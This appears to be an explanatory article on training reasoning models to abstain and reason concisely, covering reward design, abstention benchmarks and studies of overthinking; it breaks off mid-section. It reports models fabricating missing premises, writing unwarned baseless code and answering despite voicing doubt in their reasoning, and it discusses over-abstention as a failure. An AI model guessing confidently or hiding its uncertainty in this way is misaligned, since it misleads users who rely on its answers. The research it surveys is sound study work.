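# Training reasoning models to reason concisely and abstain when uncertain

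## What does it mean for a reasoning model to abstain, and how is it trained?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning, usually called a chain of thought, before its final answer. Researchers measure the length of this reasoning in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model produces one after another. A reasoning model abstains when it declines to give a definite answer because it lacks the knowledge or the question lacks necessary information. Reasoning models often guess when they should abstain, and they often reason for longer than the answer requires. Several methods of fine-tuning (further training of a model that already works) aim to correct one or both of these problems.

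In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe how they turned an ordinary language model into the first version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They told the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another, and they rewarded correct answers in the right format. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning. Even so, the reasoning grew during training to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and the model checked its steps and tried alternative solutions more often. Its accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The finished R1 still overthinks some simple questions, meaning that it continues reasoning after this has stopped improving the answer.

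*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025), a collection of 20 datasets for testing abstention, counts any response that doesn't directly answer the question as abstention. Examples include "I don't know", a request for the missing fact, and an explanation of why the question has no answer. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao et al., 2024), a survey of the field, treats abstention as a matter of degree, so a disclaimer followed by a guess counts as partial abstention. It also includes refusals of harmful requests. We exclude those refusals below, because a model that declines to explain how to pick a lock may know how to do it.

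### Four kinds of unanswerable question

A question counts as unanswerable here whenever the model should abstain, which can happen for more than one reason. For example, the question of who won a village chess tournament in 1974 has a recorded answer, and a very large model may have been trained on it, but most models cannot reliably produce the name. For those models, it is an unknown question.

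An underspecified question lacks a necessary fact that can't be inferred from what is given. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give at a prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. Other questions rest on a false premise, such as asking in which year Einstein won his second Nobel Prize, when he won only one. Still others have no known answer. Nobody can say exactly how many people were alive on the first day of the year 1000, and adding detail to the question would not help.

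Whether a question is unknown depends on the model. Whether it is underspecified, rests on a false premise or has no known answer depends on the question. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), another survey, makes the contrast exact for unknown questions and questions without a known answer. Write θ for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and Q for the set of question-and-answer pairs (q, a) that express one piece of knowledge. The knowledge is unknown to the model if

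$$P_\theta(a \mid q) < \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } (q,a) \in Q,$$

which means that no phrasing of the question draws out the right answer with more than some small probability ε. Knowledge that no human has is the case where Q is empty. The parameters θ appear in the first definition and are absent from the second, so a different model can change the first verdict but not the second. The dog's weight, likewise, is missing whichever model reads the question.

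This matters for training because trainers must decide which questions the model should learn to decline. To identify unknown questions, they must test the particular model. *BARREL* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2025), a training method for factual questions, samples many answers from the model and counts a question as known if at least one is right. These labels may be wrong for the model's successor. Underspecified questions are easier to obtain because trainers can make them by editing. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) uses school mathematics problems from an earlier benchmark, each with a single variable removed, and these labels hold for every model. The edit can be very small. In a pair of questions from *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026),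 the model should answer when asked for the release date of "the 2006 film *Casino Royale*" but abstain when the year is removed, because more than one film has that title.

The division is less clear in practice. Itai and colleagues test the limits of a model's knowledge with questions about invented works, such as who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*. Nobody could answer this, so under the division above it counts as a question with a false premise. A model may learn to decline questions about made-up titles without learning to decline questions about real but obscure ones. Noticing a false premise also takes knowledge. Every model should object to the question about Einstein's prizes, but a model with no reliable record of those prizes has no basis for doing so.

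### Learning by imitation

The simplest way to teach abstention is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example responses. Trainers collect questions x₁, x₂, … and, for each, a response o* that they would like to see. They then adjust the parameters to make those responses more probable, which amounts to minimising

$$-\sum_i \log P_\theta(o_i^* \mid x_i).$$

For a reasoning model, the example response contains a chain of thought as well as an answer. *Abstain-R1* (2026) used DeepSeek-V3 to write about 4,600 such responses to questions from AbstentionBench. When the answer is unknown, the example can end in "Sorry, I don't know", as in BARREL. In an older method called R-Tuning, each example contains the correct answer followed by "I am sure" if the starting model got the question right, or "I am unsure" if it didn't, according to *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention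 without Learning to Abstain* (2026).

SFT trains the model to imitate a fixed set of examples and weights them all equally, regardless of what the model would have written itself. It cannot mark a response as bad. Wen and colleagues cite two studies in which SFT on abstention examples made models too cautious, and they declined questions they should have answered. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own attempts, so it can mark bad ones.

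### Learning from scored attempts

Most of the relevant methods use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics. One round of GRPO works as follows.

The current model receives a question and writes a group of G responses. These differ because the model picks each token partly at random. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64, and Guo and colleagues used 16 for R1. A rule or a second model then gives each response a reward r, for instance 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 if it does not. Next, the algorithm works out how each response compares with the rest of its group. This quantity is the advantage:

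$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

In words, the advantage is the response's reward minus the group's mean reward, with the difference divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Finally, the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. It limits how far a single update can profit from shifting a response's probability, and it penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference copy. An earlier algorithm, proximal policy optimization, trains a separate model, usually of comparable size, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's mean instead, which saves much memory.

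Suppose that 4 of 16 responses are correct and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. In this basic form, every token in a response shares that response's advantage, so training also reinforces unnecessary steps in correct responses. A process reward avoids this by scoring the reasoning as well as the final answer.

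If all 16 responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group provides no signal about which response to prefer. This happens on questions the model always gets right, and also on questions where every response is a wrong guess with the same penalty. Trainers can change what counts as a good response by changing the reward, while keeping the algorithm the same. A ternary reward scores abstaining between a correct and a wrong answer, and a length penalty lowers the reward for each extra token.

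However, a reward can't reinforce a behaviour that never appears in the group of sampled responses. If a model abstains on a given question once in a thousand attempts, the chance that a group of 16 contains an abstention is about 1.6%, and a group of 64 raises it only to about 6%.

There is some direct evidence that this is a practical obstacle. *Mem-π* (2026) trained a memory component for AI agents to choose between producing text and abstaining. When the two options started out equally likely, the abstention rate settled within about 100 training steps. When the abstention token started with a probability near zero, the rate rose slowly to about 21% and never reached the level of the other run. This task differs from declining a question, but the mechanism is the same. In a more closely related experiment, *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) trained models on problems with missing premises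 and found that, without preliminary SFT, reinforcement learning was slower and ended at a lower score on the same training budget.

*DeepSeekMath* reports a related result for correct answers. Reinforcement learning raised the share of problems on which the most common answer among several samples was right, but not the share on which at least one sample was right. Training made good responses more frequent but does not seem to have enabled the model to solve new problems. The result comes from one 7-billion-parameter model tested on mathematics, and the paper suggests that its narrow choice of questions and simple sampling may be part of the reason.

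BARREL and *Abstain-R1* begin with SFT because a model that almost never says "I don't know" gives GRPO few abstentions to reinforce. Once SFT has taught the model to abstain, reinforcement learning teaches it when to do so. The first version of R1 improved enormously without SFT, but it could already solve 15.6% of the AIME problems before reinforcement learning, so there were correct answers to reinforce.

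### Counting the outcomes

To judge whether the training worked, researchers sort responses by what the question called for and what the model did. The table follows Wen and colleagues, and each N is a number of responses.

| Question | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | N₁ | N₂ | N₃ |
| Unanswerable | – | N₄ | N₅ |

(The dash is not quite strict, since a lucky guess at an unknown question can be right.) Three measures follow from the table:

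- Accuracy is the share of answerable questions that the model answers correctly, N₁ / (N₁ + N₂ + N₃).
- Abstention recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains, N₅ / (N₄ + N₅).
- The false abstention rate is the share of answerable questions on which the model abstains, N₃ / (N₁ + N₂ + N₃).

Three hypothetical models take a test with 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions. The first always abstains. The second never abstains, and answers 80 of the answerable questions correctly. The third abstains selectively. It answers 74 of the answerable questions correctly and 16 wrongly, and abstains on the other 10. It also abstains on 70 of the unanswerable questions.

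| Model | Accuracy | Abstention recall | False abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always abstains | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Never abstains | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Selective | 74% | 70% | 10% |

By abstention recall alone the best model is the one that never answers anything. By accuracy alone it is the one that always guesses.

The problem remains if we merge the columns into one number. If we count every correct answer and every proper abstention as a success, the model that always abstains scores 50% and the model that never abstains scores 40%. That ranking depends on half the test questions being unanswerable. If a tenth were unanswerable, the same models would score 10% and 72%. Yang and colleagues point out a similar flaw in truthfulness, the share of responses that are not wrong answers. A model can score 100% on this measure by refusing every question. Wen and colleagues conclude that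 no single metric is enough and recommend reporting several together.

The names and formulas of these measures vary between papers. Itai and colleagues call abstention recall the "abstention rate", but Wen and colleagues use that term for the share of all questions on which the model abstains. The recall formula in Wen and colleagues' survey also adds N₂ to the denominator, so that a wrong answer to an answerable question counts as a missed chance to abstain. With that formula, the selective model's recall is about 60% instead of 70%.

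The reason for including N₂ is that many tests label questions as answerable without regard to the model, so a question still counts as answerable when the model doesn't know the answer. Suppose the model that never abstains learned to decline exactly the 20 answerable questions it now gets wrong. Its accuracy would stay at 80%, but its false abstention rate would rise from 0 to 20%. Strictly, an abstention is false only if the model could have answered correctly, and a test that scores only the final response can't show whether it could have.

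None of these measures captures calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Measuring calibration requires the model to state its confidence. These measures depend on a judge to decide which responses are abstentions. Kirichenko and colleagues used a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, whose verdicts were 88% accurate on a hand-labelled sample. Because about one verdict in eight was wrong, a difference of a point or two in abstention recall is weak evidence that one model abstains better than another.

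## Why do reasoning models answer questions they should decline?

Even before developers trained language models to reason, the models answered many questions they should have declined. Reasoning training made the problem worse in the experiments that compare models before and after it. The leading explanation is that neither this training nor most of the tests developers use to rank models gives any credit for abstaining.

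### What AbstentionBench measured

Kirichenko and colleagues built AbstentionBench by reviewing 82 existing datasets and keeping those in which at least some questions call for abstaining. They made three more by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems. The resulting 20 datasets contain over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Besides underspecified questions, false premises and questions without a known answer, these include subjective questions, whose answers depend on a personal viewpoint, and stale questions, whose answers changed after the model's training data ended. Few of them test whether a model knows an obscure fact, so the benchmark provides little evidence about unknown questions.

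The judge model read only the final answers, not the chains of thought. Kirichenko and colleagues report mainly abstention recall, because models were usually right when they abstained. Across datasets, recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions about topics such as future events and unsolved problems to close to zero on medical questions with the patient's details removed. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B had the best averages, but no model led on every dataset.

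Larger models did not do noticeably better. Average recall hardly changed between the versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. More accurate models weren't reliably better either. On the mathematics problems with deleted context, accuracy and recall rose together across models, but on questions with stale answers, the more accurate models tended to abstain less.

A later experiment suggests that larger models are better at declining some kinds of impossible request. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on 270 programming requests, nearly all of them impossible to satisfy as written. Some requests were mathematically impossible or contradictory, such as counting the exact number of distinct items in a stream with a fixed amount of memory. On these, models with at most 7 billion parameters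 produced baseless code 84% of the time, compared with 32% for models with at least 80 billion. When the request named a plausible software package or feature that doesn't exist, the rate fell only from 88% to 61%. A model can work out a contradiction from the request itself, but it needs reliable knowledge of what exists to notice an invented package. The models differed in more than size, so size may not explain the whole gap. Two models from one family, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, produced baseless code at the same overall rate.

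### Before and after reasoning training

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were made from. One was a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, and the other was s1.1, made from Qwen 2.5 32B. Abstention fell by 24% on average. It fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training is meant to improve, although s1.1 became more accurate on answerable questions in those subjects.

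The reasoning models often made up the missing information and then solved the completed problem. Their chains of thought contained more expressions of uncertainty than their final answers did, so a model could write in its reasoning that a quantity was missing and still give a number as its answer. The comparison covers only two pairs of models, which is a small sample. Both reasoning models also learned by imitating another model's chains of thought, so the comparison can't show what reinforcement learning does.

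Kirichenko and colleagues used Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Training started from a base version of Llama 3.1, which had only learned to predict text. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The second, direct preference optimization, used pairs of responses to train the model to favour the preferred one. The third was reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that a program can verify, such as the correct answer to a mathematics problem.

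Abstention recall mostly rose over the first two stages and then fell in the third, but on problems with missing context it dropped sharply during SFT. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the SFT examples included few such problems. The gains on other problems call for some caution because Tülu's training data included part of a dataset that AbstentionBench also uses.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) isolated the last stage in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They used reinforcement learning to train four models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. In every prompt, they told the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. In the standard version of the training, all the problems had answers. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and a wrong answer or an abstention earned 0.

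They then measured how often the models abstained on three sets of unanswerable questions. Abstention fell for every model. On 600 mathematics word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate dropped from 30% to 8%, and the other three models abstained on at most 1% after training. On unanswerable factual questions, which were unrelated to the training problems, the four trained models abstained between 1% and 16% of the time.

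Shi and colleagues scored abstention strictly, counting a response only if the words "I don't know" appeared in the box for the final answer. A response that explained what was missing but put something else in the box counted as a failure, although it might have counted as an abstention on AbstentionBench. The same rule applied before and after training, so it doesn't explain the fall in abstentions. Adding some unanswerable problems to the training reversed most of the fall in three of the four models, and a later section examines that remedy.

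GRPO's advantage calculation shows why abstentions disappear under such a reward. In the earlier group of 16 responses, the 4 correct ones had an advantage of about +1.73 and the other 12 about −0.58. Suppose 2 of those 12 are abstentions. The 14 responses that attempt an answer then have an average advantage of (4 × 1.73 − 10 × 0.58) / 14, or about +0.08, while the abstentions have −0.58. Training therefore makes attempts more probable as a class and abstentions less probable, even though most of the attempts were wrong. Shi and colleagues used proximal policy optimization instead of GRPO, but it also favors attempts over abstentions under this reward.

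### Why guessing never loses

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make this into a general argument about tests. Suppose that a test awards 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, and let p be the probability that the model's best guess is correct. The expected scores are

$$E[\text{guess}] = p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot 0 = p, \qquad E[\text{abstain}] = 0.$$

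If a correct answer earns one point and both wrong answers and abstentions earn zero, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. For example, guessing a stranger's birthday at random earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. On 1,000 questions with a 10% chance of guessing each one correctly, a model that always guesses would average 100 points and make about 900 errors. A model that always abstains would rank lower because it would score zero, even though it would make no errors.

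Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade responses on a scale, but under its rubric "I don't know" may score lower than an answer with factual errors.

They propose telling the model a confidence threshold t in the question's instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score of a guess is then

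$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75 the deduction is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). A model that is 60% sure would expect to lose 0.6 points by answering and should abstain, whereas one that is 90% sure would expect to gain 0.6. Ordinary right-or-wrong grading is the case where t is zero.

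Changing the penalty for wrong answers can substantially reorder a ranking of models. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) rescored published results from 2024 for eight models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. GPT-4o ranked second by accuracy, answering 38.2% of the questions correctly and 60.8% incorrectly. When each error lost a point, it fell to sixth, below Claude 3 Haiku, which had answered only 5.1% correctly but had declined about three quarters of the questions. All eight models scored below zero, so a program that always abstained would have beaten them. Ravikumar accepts that its score would not measure ability, and recommends publishing scores at several penalties alongside each model's abstention rate.

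### What the incentives leave unexplained

The expected-score argument applies directly to reinforcement learning, where the score is the reward. It applies less directly to public benchmarks, because a leaderboard doesn't adjust a model's parameters. For benchmarks, the argument also assumes that developers choose training methods and models according to their leaderboard results. Kalai and colleagues argue plausibly that developers do this, but don't measure whether they do.

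A larger gap is that the incentive to guess applies to unknown questions, where a guess may be right, but the AbstentionBench models also answered underspecified ones. If the dog's weight is missing, no particular dose is correct, so p is effectively zero and guessing earns no more than abstaining. The most likely explanation is that a model trained on thousands of problems that all have answers learns to produce an answer whether or not the next problem has one. Ravikumar cites an experiment by Yin and colleagues that fits this explanation. Reinforcement learning on school mathematics, with no tools involved, made models more likely to call software tools they did not have.

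SFT made Tülu worse at noticing missing context before any reinforcement learning took place, so rewards don't explain the whole problem. The two reasoning models in the AbstentionBench comparison had also learned from written examples. When models learn by imitation, their willingness to decline depends on how often the examples show a model declining.

Rewards for guessing also don't explain why the model lacks the answer. Kalai and colleagues trace this to pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't infer them from others. Their analysis implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. Later training can teach the model to abstain on questions it would get wrong, but only if it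 can tell which ones they are.

There is some evidence that models recognise more unanswerable questions than they decline. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt (instructions given to the model before the question) describing when to abstain. With it, both ordinary and reasoning models declined a larger share of the questions they should decline, with no significant increase in the share of abstentions that were mistaken. The researchers doubt that this fixes the underlying weakness in reasoning about uncertainty. Results from Shi and colleagues also suggest that instructions have limited effect, since their models were told throughout training that they could say "I don't know" and almost stopped saying it.

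In a September 2026 paper discussing these findings, Ravikumar argues that the problem can't be fully solved unless the main benchmarks stop scoring abstention at zero. The paper reports no new experiments. He relies partly on a theorem by Bastounis and colleagues, which shows that a system that always answers, and answers every rephrasing of a question consistently, must be wrong infinitely often on certain problems, including some in arithmetic. But Ravikumar doesn't claim that current language models are consistent in this sense, so the theorem can't establish what those models need. His case for changing the benchmarks therefore depends on the incentive argument.

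He also considers the objection that training for honesty has already made models abstain more appropriately, without any change to the benchmarks. He replies that such training helps when a model can detect its own uncertainty, but conjectures that it does not help when the model is confident but wrong. He would give up the claim that reform is necessary if training alone brought errors below 10% on a suitable test of questions that the available information cannot settle.

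### How current models stand

AA-Omniscience, a prominent benchmark from the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, already penalises guessing. It asks difficult factual questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. A correct answer adds a point, a wrong answer subtracts one, and declining scores zero, so answering raises a model's expected score only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. The net score runs from −100 to 100. Unlike most of AbstentionBench, AA-Omniscience tests questions that have answers the model may not know.

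Scores have risen quickly. Soon after the launch in November 2025, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models scored above zero, led by Gemini 3 Pro at 13. In spring 2026 the best score Artificial Analysis listed was 33, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and GPT-6 Astra later reached 44. The October 2026 edition, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, has Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Its results aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones because it dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

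The net score can hide very different habits. Artificial Analysis also publishes accuracy and what it calls the hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct. Any two of the three figures determine the third. If C is the share correct, N the net score and H the hallucination rate, with all three written as fractions, then

$$N = C - H(1-C), \quad\text{so}\quad C = \frac{N+H}{1+H}.$$

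Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies it answered about 59% of the questions correctly. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model, at 68%. The rest of the table follows from the published figures, with rounding.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |

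Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but when it didn't get a question right, it gave a wrong answer about two thirds of the time instead of declining. Gemini 4 Carbon declined most of the questions it could not answer, and got the higher net score. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, but it isn't among the top three by net score, so it can have answered no more than about half of the questions correctly. A model doesn't need much knowledge to have a low rate. In the earlier edition, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters.

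These differences count against the view that benchmark incentives alone determine how often a model guesses. At the launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) put Claude 4.5 Haiku's hallucination rate at 28%, less than a third of the rates for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the developers of all three were competing on much the same leaderboards. Recent progress also lends some support to the objection that Ravikumar considers, but can't settle it. AA-Omniscience itself rewards abstention, so developers may have trained their models with it in mind, and it doesn't contain the kind of question on which he proposes to test his claim.

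The recent evidence is much less encouraging for requests that can't be met. Dasu and colleagues tested 17 models on such requests and found that 54% of responses contained baseless code, while 31% declined. The rate of baseless code ranged from 23% for the best model to 90% for the worst. Across all models, two thirds of the responses with baseless code gave the user no warning. The models had plenty of room to decline more often, because only one of their 1,547 responses to solvable requests was a false abstention.

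The wording of a request made a large difference. The models caught 86% of misspelled package names but wrote code for 94% of the correctly spelled fictional ones. They also failed more often when the request looked like routine work than when it was phrased as a question. Dasu and colleagues tested only open-weight models, so their figures don't show how GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 would respond.

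## Does longer reasoning help when the answer is out of reach?

When a model can't reach the answer to a question, reasoning for longer rarely helps it find the answer and often doesn't lead it to abstain. Several studies found that reasoning models write more when a question is unanswerable, and more before wrong answers than before right ones. But in most of these studies each model decided how much to write, so long reasoning and wrong answers may have a common cause, and shortening the reasoning might not prevent the errors.

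### How models respond to a missing premise

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, compared seven reasoning models with five ordinary ones on mathematics problems that lack a necessary fact. Write P for the premises of a problem, Q for its question, and F(P, Q) for the set of answers that follow logically from the premises. Removing a premise P_i creates a missing-premise problem if

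$$|F(P,Q)| = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad |F(P \setminus \{P_i\},\,Q)| \neq 1.$$

In words, the complete problem has exactly one answer, and the shortened problem has none or several.

The largest of the four test sets comes from 582 school mathematics problems, with one number deleted from each and any that remained solvable removed by hand. In one problem, Kyle paid $19.50 for last year's best-selling book, and the solver must find the original price without being given the discount. The table shows results for six of the twelve models.

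| Model | Type | Tokens, complete problem | Tokens, premise missing | Abstained, premise missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Ordinary | 246 | 219 | 44.0% |
| o1 | Reasoning | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | Reasoning | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Reasoning | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

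Most of the reasoning models wrote roughly two to four times as much when a premise was missing, while the ordinary models wrote slightly less. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek made by training a version of Qwen2.5-32B on R1's output, wrote about ten times as much on the incomplete problems as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and abstained little more than half as often.

OpenAI's o1 is an exception. It also wrote more than twice as much when a premise was missing, but it abstained slightly more often than any of the ordinary models. On a small set of competition problems, it abstained 30.8% of the time, twice as often as GPT-4o. Recognizing that a hard problem is missing a premise can take mathematical work, so some of the extra reasoning may be useful there.

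Much of the extra text is guesswork about what the question might mean. In R1's responses, the combined count of "perhaps", "maybe" and "might" rose from about 4 on complete problems to about 45 on incomplete ones. The reasoning model s1.1 wrote dozens of paragraphs trying to evaluate ((γ)) + Ξ, an expression that Fan and colleagues had generated at random. It considered mathematical constants, the programming language APL and the chemistry of surface tension, then treated the two letters as Greek numerals, added 3 and 60, and answered 63.

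The models often questioned early on whether they had enough information. Fan and colleagues had GPT-4o read each chain of thought paragraph by paragraph and mark where the model first expressed this doubt. On the school problems, R1 expressed it in 95.5% of its responses, on average in the second paragraph, yet abstained in only 16.5%. GPT-4o's verdicts were unstable, so the researchers ran the check three times. They give these rates only for problems with a missing premise. If R1 also voices early doubts about many problems it can solve, the 95.5% is weaker evidence that it recognizes when a premise is missing.

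Tsvilodub and colleagues found something similar in newer models. They used a judge model to mark the sentences that mentioned missing information, and the first appeared within about the first quarter of the reasoning. A later section describes how they trained models to stop soon after that point.

Their comparison of reasoning models with instruction-tuned versions from the same families adds six pairs to the two in AbstentionBench. As a group, the instruction-tuned models did better at abstaining than at answering, mainly because of four of the six pairs, whereas every reasoning model did worse at abstaining. The evidence that the reasoning models wrote more on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones is weaker, with a probability of only 85%. The four models that the researchers later fine-tuned averaged 1,261 tokens on unanswerable questions, about 20% more than the 1,055 they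 averaged on answerable ones.

That is far less than the doubling or quadrupling in the earlier experiment. One likely reason is that Tsvilodub and colleagues warned the models that information might be missing and told them to stop reasoning immediately if it was, while Fan and colleagues gave no such instruction. The two groups also tested different models on different mixtures of questions.

### How people handle similar questions

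An unanswerable question might simply take more work than an answerable one. To get a human reference point, Tsvilodub and colleagues recruited 126 people online and analysed the responses of the 83 who passed an attention check. Each person saw six questions from a pool of 24, half mathematical and half common-sense. They first chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", then typed either the answer or an explanation of why there wasn't one.

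The participants recognised unanswerable questions more often than chance, though they were better at recognising answerable ones. All the reasoning models abstained less reliably than the participants. The time people took did not differ credibly between the two kinds of question (estimated difference 0.03 on a logarithmic scale, 95% credible interval −0.14 to 0.19). On the mathematics problems alone, people took slightly longer over the answerable ones, but the credible interval for this difference also reached zero.

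These results don't establish that the effort was equal, because the interval allows a modest difference in either direction. Response time is also a rough measure of reasoning, since it includes reading and typing. And participants had seen an example of each kind of question beforehand, which may have made missing information easier to spot. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore treat the study as a benchmark for the models and make no claims about human reasoning in general. Still, the study gives no evidence that unanswerable questions require extra work. The earlier table suggests they don't, since the ordinary models abstained on nearly half of the incomplete problems after about 200 tokens.

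### Two ways to reach a wrong answer

Wrong answers also tend to come with longer reasoning when the question does have an answer. In pilot studies for BARREL, Yang and colleagues gave five reasoning models multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Wrong responses were longer than right ones in every model, by 33% for DeepSeek-R1, between 55% and 116% for three models trained on R1's output, and 137% for QwQ-32B.

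On another multiple-choice test, CommonsenseQA, the wrong responses were on average about twice as long as the correct ones. On school mathematics the average difference was 34%, but this came almost entirely from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The three models trained on R1's output used between 142 and 151 tokens whether they were right or wrong. So the link between length and error depends on the model and the kind of question.

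Yang and colleagues then read wrong responses to see how the reasoning had failed. They named the most common pattern last-minute guessing, in which the model searches at length without reaching a conclusion, then suddenly commits to an answer. For example, they asked R1-Distill-Llama-8B for the colour of the liqueur Parfait d'Amour, which is purple, and allowed it to abstain. The model considered golden, yellowish and amber, wrote that it wasn't sure and might have to look the answer up later, and then answered golden.

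In second-thought spiralling, the model reaches the correct answer and then rejects it after further reasoning. When the researchers asked the same model who composed the opera *Turandot*, it first produced Puccini, the correct answer. It then questioned whether he had written the work, brought up another version by someone else, and settled on Prokofiev. The example shows that the category's boundary is unclear, because the model had mentioned Puccini without ever committing to him.

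The researchers sorted 50 wrong responses from each of three models by hand:

| Pattern | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-minute guessing | 29 | 25 | 24 |
| Second-thought spiralling | 14 | 16 | 19 |
| Wrongly confirming an early false assumption | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Changing the meaning of the question | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Last-minute guessing accounts for 78 of the 150 errors and second-thought spiralling for 49. A model that ends with a guess should have abstained, and stopping it sooner helps only if it then abstains. In second-thought spiralling, the model has already found the right answer and should keep it, so stopping earlier might have produced a correct response in about a third of the 150 errors.

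Yang and colleagues counted these patterns only in incorrect responses, so we can't tell how often a last-minute guess is right or how often a second thought corrects a mistake. Training that suppressed second thoughts could also remove useful corrections.

### Why the correlation proves little

Hard questions lead to both long reasoning and wrong answers. Suppose a model writes 300 tokens on each of 100 easy questions and gets 90 right, then writes 900 tokens on each of 100 hard questions and gets 40 right. Length is constant within each group, so it can't explain why the model gets some questions right and others wrong. Even so, the average lengths differ:

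$$\text{correct: } \frac{90 \cdot 300 + 40 \cdot 900}{130} \approx 485, \qquad \text{wrong: } \frac{10 \cdot 300 + 60 \cdot 900}{70} \approx 814.$$

The wrong answers are 68% longer, which is well within the range Yang and colleagues found on TruthfulQA. Their comparison doesn't control for difficulty, so we can't tell from it whether the models would have made fewer errors by writing less.

The missing-premise experiment controls for difficulty better, because each school problem appears both complete and with a number deleted. But the researchers varied only the premise and observed the length, so their results show that a missing premise leads reasoning models to write more, not that writing more prevents abstention. Among the reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini wrote the least on the incomplete problems and abstained the most, but four of the other five come from other developers and differ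 in more than how much they write.

In one small training experiment, Fan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 50 of R1's responses to unsolvable formulas. Afterwards the model wrote longer responses, both to school problems and when a premise was missing, and abstained less. However, R1 had abstained on only 6% of those formulas, so nearly all the examples were long responses that ended in an answer. The model may have abstained less because it learned to write at length or because it learned to answer anyway.

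### Changing the amount of reasoning

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, varied the amount of reasoning. They gave 14 models questions from three tests of factual knowledge, without search or other tools. SimpleQA and FACTS Parametric ask mostly for single facts, while FRAMES requires the model to combine several. They told most models to answer only if sure and otherwise to say "I don't know", but dropped this instruction for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 because it made each decline over 80% of the questions.

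The researchers controlled the reasoning in three ways. Some models have a setting for reasoning effort, such as low, medium or high. Others accept a budget of reasoning tokens. For five open-weight models, they appended the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop, which made it continue.

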